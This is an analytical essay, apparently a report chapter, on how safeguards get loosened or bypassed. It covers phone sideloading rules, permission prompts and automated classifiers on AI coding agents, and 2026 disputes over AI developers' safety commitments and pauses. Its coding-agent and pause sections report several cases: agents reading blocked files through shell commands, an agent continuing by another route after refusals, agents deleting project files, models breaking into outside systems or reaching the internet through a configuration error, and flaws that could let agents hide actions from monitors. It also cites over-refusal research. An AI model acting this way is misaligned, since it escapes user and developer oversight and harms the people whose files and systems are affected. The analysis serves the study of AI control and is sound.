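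Apple's wider response to the EU's Digital Markets Act resembles circumvention by a company. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes how Apple complied with each demand but added terms that helped it keep its position. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to outside offers. A year later, the Commission found in its first review of the law that some gatekeepers were sidestepping their obligations.

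The Commission welcomed the latest terms and promised to monitor them. PocketGamer.biz's *Apple's new EU App Store terms face backlash* reports that 18 organisations representing developers and digital businesses believe the terms still break the law. They object to the fees and to the registration, review and contracts that Apple requires for apps it doesn't sell.

Apple (2026) defends notarisation as protection for users. It argues that nobody supervises an app on a developer's website the way Apple supervises its store, so a malicious developer could harm people for a long time before anyone noticed. This is a reason to check apps for malware, but it doesn't justify a commission on their sales. Similar openings followed in Japan in December 2025 and Brazil in June 2026, according to Baksheev.

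### Google's plan for verified developers

In August 2025 Google announced that phones it certifies, which include most Android phones outside China, would by default install only apps from developers who had verified their identity. The rule would cover sideloaded apps as well as those on Google Play. Developers have to provide a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and in some cases government identification (Jacobs, *Android won't kill sideloading after all*).

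Critics said this would in effect end sideloading. In November Google promised an exception for experienced users, which it calls the advanced flow, and Forsythe explained how it works in a March 2026 post. The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching her, restarts the phone and proves her identity. She must then wait a day and confirm the change before she can install apps from unverified developers.

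The delay is meant to protect people who are on the phone to a scammer, who may claim that their savings are in danger and talk them through each warning. Restarting the phone ends the call, and the one-day wait gives the victim time to speak to someone else. Someone who wants an app for their own reasons loses little by waiting. The advanced flow therefore mostly hinders the people it is meant to stop, which a longer series of clicks wouldn't do. Google cites an estimate that scams cost consumers $442 billion in a year, but this covers scams of every kind, and the share involving malicious apps is unknown.

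The exception is broader than many owners need. Overriding Gatekeeper on a Mac admits one app, but the advanced flow admits apps from every unverified developer, either for seven days or indefinitely. Suppose an owner chooses the indefinite option to install one game. If a scammer calls her a year later and tells her to install a malicious app, she will see only a warning with an "Install anyway" button. An exception for a single app or developer would not have covered the scammer's app.

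Google also made the rule easier to satisfy. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that Google estimates registering an app takes less than ten minutes, and that students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing identification. Google originally set that limit at 20.

The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). It first covered apps from seven stores, including Google's and Samsung's. These apps were the easiest to cover, as developers had already registered over 99% of the apps on Google Play by June, according to Forsythe. From January 2027 Google will extend the rule to every country and, over several months, to every source of apps.

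According to Google, registered apps account for more than 99% of Android installations worldwide. The remainder may still affect many people, because the figure counts installations, not owners. If the average phone has 40 apps and 1% of all installations are unregistered, there are an average of 0.4 unregistered apps per phone, which could mean one app on 40% of phones or ten apps on 4%.

### Owners who choose and owners who are deceived

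Keep Android Open, a campaign against the plan, argues that people bought Android phones believing they could run any software they chose, and that Google is taking this away without their consent. Its supporters include F-Droid, the Tor Project and EFF. The campaign overstates its case in saying the plan irrevocably blocks this right, because the advanced flow still lets people exercise it. Its more persuasive point is that Google delivers the advanced flow through its own background software, and can restrict or remove it without updating the operating system. This worry has some basis, since Apple removed a quick override from the Mac in 2024.

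Opponents also distrust Google's motives. EFF points out that Google announced the plan while fighting a court order that told it to stop punishing developers who use rival app stores, and that compulsory registration could give Google a new way to protect its own store. Google intends registration to stop criminals returning under new names, but it also ends anonymity for anyone who wants to distribute an app widely, which could endanger developers whose apps help people avoid censorship.

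Verification should make it harder for a criminal to return after Google blocks him, though he may be able to use a stolen identity or pay someone to register for him. Verification doesn't establish that an app is safe. To find out how much the rule helps, Google could publish infection rates for sideloaded apps before and after it takes effect, in countries that adopt it at different times. The first four countries offer little evidence so far, because the rule began with the official stores and, according to Google, most of the malware comes from elsewhere.

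Campaigners mostly describe an owner who understands and accepts the risk, while Google mostly describes one being deceived by a criminal. Both kinds of owner exist, and because they press the same button, the phone can't easily detect which one is using it.

A phone's owner has a better claim to decide for herself whether to get round a control than an employee does, because she risks mainly her own money and privacy. When an employee evades a rule at work, her employer owns the computer and the data, and will bear most of the loss if something goes wrong. The phone owner's claim is weaker when a bank has to refund her or when a worm spreads from her phone to others, and it doesn't extend to her employer's email if she reads it on a jailbroken phone.

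An employer usually restricts software to protect itself, but Apple and Google also earn commission from the stores that their restrictions favour. An owner who installs a reputable rival store may reduce that income without making her phone less secure. This is partly why phone owners and developers could take complaints to copyright officials and competition regulators, whereas an employee who finds a rule unworkable usually has to persuade the organisation that wrote it.

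## Permission prompts and sandboxes on AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer to carry out a task the user describes. Many agents prompt the user for permission before they act, and may do so dozens of times a day. Users approve almost every request or configure the agent not to prompt them. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, began replacing these prompts with automated review by default. Automated review probably stops more dangerous commands than the average user does, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

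### How an agent asks

The language model in a coding agent can't run anything itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model writes a request, such as a command to run a project's tests, and a surrounding program called the harness controls whether it is carried out. The harness returns the result to the model, which makes its next request. A session can include hundreds of these steps. Commands run with the user's privileges, so a mistaken one can delete any file the user could delete.

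With manual approval, Claude Code lets the agent read files freely but prompts the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. A command that no rule permits doesn't run until the user approves it, so this is a default-deny control in which the user can override every refusal. Most of the refusals are false denials, because they block actions the user wants, such as running the tests. At ten seconds each, 100 prompts in a day would take the user about 17 minutes, plus the time needed to return to what they were doing.

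### Ways to be asked less

The simplest way to reduce the prompts is to approve a command and set the harness to allow similar ones without prompting, either for the session or permanently. But "similar" is hard to define. When Zhong and colleagues asked the agent Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a long script and offered a standing rule for the editing command inside it. That rule would have covered edits to any file.

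Users can also write allow rules in a settings file. A rule for one code-formatting tool is narrow, but a rule for every command that starts with `python` is almost unlimited, because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs. The Python rule is an over-grant, like the generated SELinux rule for `var_t`.

A sandbox limits which files and network connections the agent's commands can reach, so the harness can run those commands without asking the user. Of the six agents Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor turn a sandbox on by default, three others offer one as an option, and OpenCode has none. Sandboxes too cause false denials when a job needs something outside them. Codex and Cursor then ask whether to run the command again without the sandbox.

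In bypass mode, which some users call "YOLO mode", the agent acts without asking at all.

Automated review gives the decision to another language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one version. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. A classifier allows or blocks most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

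### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rejected plans show that users don't agree to everything, but a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, not because it is unsafe. Plans are also easier to judge because they describe the work in words, while a permission prompt often shows only code.

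In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command outright, and another 43% have rules for Python or similar tools that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case almost everyone who writes a rule allows nearly everything, or only of those who write rules, in which case about 24% of all active users do.

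Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both people who once approved a narrow rule and people who never see a prompt. A clearer figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. Some of those may run on disposable machines with nothing valuable on them, where bypassing the prompts is reasonable.

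### The planted command

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding exercise. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. If they approved the command, nothing harmful ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the planted command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

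The fall resembles the habituation in the app store experiment, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted command. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The classifier caught 937 of the planted commands and missed 116. The testers refused only six of those it missed, so a system that required both to approve would have caught 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

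This experiment probably underestimates how carefully people protect their own work. The paid testers had no files to lose, and those who wanted to finish had little reason to study a command. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her company's database, but she may also have a deadline and a habit of clicking "yes" after months of prompts.

The 89% may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In a harder test described in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if the 52 were a random sample. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean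 up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the change's history.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

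These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones, the manual sessions would include about six cases of serious harm and the automated ones about seven. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the proportion flagged.

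The users weren't randomly assigned either. People who tried automated review before it became the default may be more experienced, or may give their agents different work. Claude Code also ignores users' very broad allow rules during automated review, so some of the difference may come from that rather than from the classifier's judgement.

The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But those blocks could be partly or mostly mistakes, because at an error rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Wrongful blocks are less annoying than prompts, because the agent usually finds another way without involving the user.

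Three cases from inside Anthropic show what a correct block can prevent. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and automated review blocked it. Some participants in the PostgreSQL experiment made a similar mistake, granting more access than was needed.

### What developers say about the prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 to see whether others recognised the same habits. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

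One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another said they had three hours to deliver some software and decided not to read anything the agent wrote. Both accounts fit the idea of a compliance budget. The second also involves a deadline, which the experiments on repairing denials left out.

In the survey, 77% of developers looked more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Concentrating on risky requests is more sensible than reading everything equally carefully, but developers have to recognise which requests are risky, and a harmless-looking command to run a script doesn't show what the script will do.

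Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, and relied on self-reports. The gap between the 48% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% who caught the planted command is a reason to doubt such reports, although the two figures come from different people in different settings.

Lack of concern about security doesn't seem to be the main reason developers approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another survey of developers, found that 62% to 68% were very or extremely concerned about each of several risks, such as unsafe commands and leaked secrets. Those who knew of more incidents did not approve actions more carefully, even after the analysis adjusted for how much they used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types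 of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Some of these people may be protecting themselves in other ways. A developer who reads all the code before using it will catch many of the agent's mistakes without reading each request. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary. This resembles shadow security. It works for bad code, which someone can correct later, but not for a leaked password.

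### Reports of lost and damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from bug trackers, and together they cover 13 agents. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers sorted the first 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked its labels. They could assign several causes to one report.

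| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| User had turned on automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| Agent reached files through shell commands that the rules for its built-in tools didn't cover | 77 | 27% |
| Filter judged a command by its wording and missed its effect | 52 | 18% |
| Sandbox didn't fit the work | 41 | 14% |
| Prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 | 11% |

Estimating the risk of automatic approval would require knowing how many sessions used it and how many of those went wrong, which the 28% doesn't show. Comparing the 28% with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode also doesn't show that bypassing prompts is barely more dangerous than being asked, because the reports cover other agents and earlier years, and include weaknesses that harmed nobody. People who lost files after turning off the prompts may also be too embarrassed to report it.

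The reports are better evidence of how controls fail. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection because it blocked the agent from a legitimate task, removing duplicate files. This left the project unprotected during every other task too, and the agent later deleted 90% of it.

Sandboxes that block legitimate work also push people to bypass them. They blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Zhong and colleagues say that repeated offers to run a command without the sandbox lead users to disable it completely. However, if a sandbox allows everything the project needs, the agent can also delete the project.

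Agents can also get round a control themselves. When a harness blocked an agent from opening a file with the built-in tool, the agent sometimes read it with a shell command instead. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking but carried on, apparently by another route, and he could not tell whether it still stayed within the limits he had set. SELinux, by contrast, applies the same rule to a file whichever command a program uses.

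Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that works more like SELinux. It asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files outside the project, and holds all the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks where an ordinary-looking command secretly destroyed files, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, Claude Code accepted the changes, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 simple tasks, YoloFS prompted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

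Because a script answered the prompts, these tests don't show whether people would read the final list of changes more carefully than they read commands. The design is still promising because it prompts users less often and describes files instead of code. Like Povey's "optimistic" access control, it can't undo the disclosure of a secret, so it has to prompt users about sensitive files beforehand.

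### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide once for a whole category of actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were part of the assigned task, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

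One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Automated review | Own rules |
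|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than people who were asked every time. Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

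The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary one, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they didn't know what would come up that day, but it gave them little protection.

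It is unclear why these participants approved more often once asked. They saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask", which may have made the requests seem more acceptable. Some approvals weren't mistakes. In the group asked about everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would want even if they hadn't requested it. The study used a short simulation with no real money or messages. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned extra people only to the rules group, but the results were similar without them.

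In the experiment's automated review group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Removing eight harmless prompts did not make participants noticeably stricter about the rest. Fatigue can't explain much of this, because even 18 prompts is far fewer than a developer sees in a day. The result suggests that a reviewer which refers every doubtful action to the user will be only as strict as the user. Claude Code's automated reviewer usually sends a blocked action back to the agent instead.

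### Stronger review or a weaker rule

Reviews of permission systems argue against letting a model take over these decisions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. They argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what she wants, and she rarely puts all of it in her instructions. The classifier's mistakes about consent support this argument. They also argue that so many companies chose human approval because it is more reliable, but this is weaker. Companies may have chosen prompts because they were easy to build and left the user responsible for the outcome, and one of the largest has since changed its default.

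Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems and tried out five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between constant prompts and automated review that users could neither inspect nor control. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting did not always produce a request. Claude once created an email draft under this setting without asking, and the only stricter option was to block the tool entirely. Codex was clearer, with automated review off until the user turned it on. These products change quickly and the observations date from May and June 2026, but they show that a user may not know when a model is making approval decisions in her place.

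Automated review also brings the control closer to default-allow, with the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described. A manual prompt stops every command that no rule permits. Anthropic's classifier starts from a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, so an action that fits none of them will probably go ahead. In principle, a person reading each command could catch a danger missing from the list, but in the planted-command study people rarely caught what the classifier missed.

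The company that runs the classifier is under pressure to loosen it, too. In Anthropic's tests, the fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of cases of overreach. Adding the slower second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more danger for fewer false denials, as an administrator does when she widens an SELinux rule. This may well be the right choice, since users would probably switch to bypass mode if about one in twelve ordinary actions were wrongly blocked. But Anthropic now makes that choice for all its users, who bear most of the loss when an agent deletes their files.

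Whether automated review improves protection depends on what the user did before. For someone in bypass mode, it adds a check where there was none. For someone who approved prompts without reading them, it probably helps a lot, because even a classifier that caught only half of dangerous commands would do far better than 13.6%. Anthropic concedes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who read every command carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

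Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with automated review, unless the user had already chosen another default. People who had set bypass mode as their default, and so had no protection, may see a single offer to switch, and keep bypass mode if they decline. The new default therefore mainly affects people who were still seeing prompts. If the share of sessions that start in bypass mode remains near 25%, automated review will have replaced the prompts without reaching many of the people who had already turned them off.

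## What the evidence predicts about pressure to loosen AI constraints

A user can loosen the controls on her own coding agent, but an AI developer can loosen them for all users, and a large customer can press the developer to do so. If these organisations behave like the administrators and nurses in earlier studies, they will relax restrictions that block useful work, especially when the harm falls on other people. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, and the US defence department demanded an end to limits on its use of Anthropic's models, but OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed their own work so that they could strengthen their controls.

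### Six predictions

| Prediction | Main grounds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to loosen rises with false denials | Barcode overrides, sandboxes that block builds | Customers whom a model rarely refuses press as hard as those it often refuses |
| People loosen at the broadest setting that costs least effort | Machine-wide log-only mode, `unsafe-inline` | Organisations exempt single tasks even when a general exemption is quicker |
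| Temporary exceptions last | DMARC policies of "none", report-only website policies | Most exceptions end on the planned date |
| Those who bear little of the harm push hardest | Suppliers who tell customers to disable SELinux | People exposed to the harm ask for looser limits just as often |
| Visible incidents tighten controls for a time | Drift theory, interviews about past incidents | Controls stay the same after an incident, or stay tight through years without one |
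| A usable approved route reduces evasion more than a stricter ban | Better repair tools, advice on shadow IT | Evasion falls at least as far under a ban alone |

The evidence for these predictions varies in strength. Counts of websites and email domains are good evidence that trial settings last, but the evidence on the effect of incidents comes mainly from interviews with employees, and the evidence for approved routes is mostly indirect. It is also easy to choose predictions that fit known events, so a match with the 2026 record is weaker support than a successful forecast would be.

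### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It used to work like a default-deny control on the company itself. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would not continue developing or deploying it until adequate safeguards were in place.

Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not yet happened.

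The pledge had therefore not yet stopped Anthropic from doing anything when the company removed it. Administrators usually disable SELinux after a denial, whereas Anthropic acted on denials it expected. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but that the stronger ones planned for more capable models might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. It also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, so a strict rule could have held back safe models. This fits the prediction about false denials if that prediction includes expected denials.

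The change was narrower than switching a control off. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its commitment to stronger ones in future. For example, security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also says it rejected defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, which would have been like enforcing a policy with `unsafe-inline`. But dropping the pledge affects every future model, so the case only partly contradicts the prediction that people choose the broadest setting.

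An exception in Anthropic's policy had already widened over three versions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the third, Anthropic starts from the lower level and commits to more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors also have strong safeguards. The exception became the ordinary rule, much as overrides became routine in Norwegian hospitals, but Williams and Freund don't report that Anthropic ever used the exception.

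Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though readers could easily think it was binding itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to think that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

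A company can loosen its safety pledges without loosening its practices. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met one of its new, non-binding goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards, and compared it with the outsiders it pays to look for them. This is only one goal, and Anthropic both set it and judged whether it had been met. Its decision in November to delay training a new model is better evidence, because the revised policy did not require the delay.

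### A customer's demand for "all lawful uses"

The defense department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models on its own AI platform. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Anthropic agreed to lift all its usage restrictions except those on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

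The department asked for the broadest permission available, a single clause covering every lawful use. That takes less effort than negotiating each use, but saving effort probably wasn't the main motive. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the department held that a private supplier should not dictate how it uses technology it has bought.

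False denials played some part. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government showed in court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that people could die if it refused during a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals it had been told about. The government still did not withdraw its demand, which counts against the idea that false denials were the main cause of the pressure.

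It is also unclear what would count as a false denial here. Everyone agrees that a company's website should load, so blocking it is a mistake, but the dispute was over whether the department legitimately needs help with mass surveillance.

The prediction about who bears the harm fits the department but not Anthropic. The people under surveillance would suffer most from misuse, while the department would suffer if Claude refused in the middle of an operation. Anthropic would bear little of the harm from surveillance either, yet it risked a contract worth up to $200 million to keep its two limits. Its leaders' beliefs and its reputation with staff and customers, neither of which counts as a direct loss, may explain this.

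The department's own ban had a temporary exception, with Hegseth allowing up to six months for a move to other technology. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) said in late September, almost seven months after the ban, that a new ruling let the department "continue to remove" the models, so the department had evidently not finished removing them. This is weak support for the prediction that temporary exceptions last, because a court had blocked the designation for part of that time.

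Courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal judge in California ruled in August that it was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a different law, holding that the company's good intentions didn't matter. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

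### Fewer needless refusals

Ordinary users have pressed developers too, mostly by complaining about refusals of harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and found that some chatbots refused many of them. Anthropic advertised its Claude 3 models in 2024 partly by saying they refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models. In 2025 OpenAI began training its models to give as much help as was safe, instead of choosing between a full answer and a flat refusal.

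These changes fit the prediction that false denials create pressure. They count against the prediction about the broadest setting, because the developers tried to better distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, which is closer to correcting an SELinux label than to disabling SELinux. A developer has to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals to tell whether such a change is a repair or an over-grant. When refusals of safe questions fall from 10% to 2%, the control has improved if harmful answers stay at 1%, but the developer has mostly loosened it if harmful answers rise to 5%.

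Developers also offer approved routes past their safeguards. Anthropic's policy lets trusted users apply for exemptions from the classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but restricted its full cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. If the prediction about approved routes is right, security researchers who get this access should try to trick the public version less often than those still waiting for it. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to admit applicants in random order, because the most trustworthy ones would probably make few attempts anyway.

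### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. In its research systems, it also paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access.

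OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By then OpenAI had assigned teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and had fixed the flaws they found.

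This fits the prediction that incidents lead to tighter controls, but the incidents may not be the only cause. In August OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules, which could have led to stricter controls even without the incidents.

It is too early to tell whether the tightening is temporary. The pauses lasted only weeks, but OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitoring continues to take up staff time, and every false alarm that staff can't clear in time stops someone's work. If the predictions are right, OpenAI's researchers will press for exemptions from the monitoring after a long period without incidents, and will press harder the more false alarms they get. This prediction would be wrong if OpenAI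 still monitored the same range of activity after two or three years without incidents.

OpenAI used a broad setting to tighten its controls, since stopping everything is quick and doesn't require anyone to find the fault first. It loosened them more selectively. According to Help Net Security, it restored a more limited way of running code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. An administrator who feared another break-in might be equally careful about returning a server to normal use.

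Outside checks of the repairs are incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

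### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

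Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay doesn't directly support the prediction about incidents. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, and OpenAI, Google and Meta reported break-ins by their models. Four months of such news may have influenced the decision even if no single event triggered it.

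The delay is harder to reconcile with the reason Anthropic gave in February, because its competitors had not all stopped. Anthropic may have been able to accept the delay because it was short. Mathur reports that leading US developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic led its nearest US rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese developer. A second delay of the same length would almost eliminate the lead over the US rival, so a longer pause would be a much stronger test of whether competition determines what developers do.

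*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This is slight evidence that caution can benefit a company financially, since other news could have moved the price. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and shareholders may have been relieved that the announcement was about something else.

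Anthropic is also adopting a weaker limit than the one it wants the law to require. To slow the use of AI to build better AI, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. One would expect this from a company that would accept a strict rule if it also applied to its rivals.

### Whether restricted systems lose

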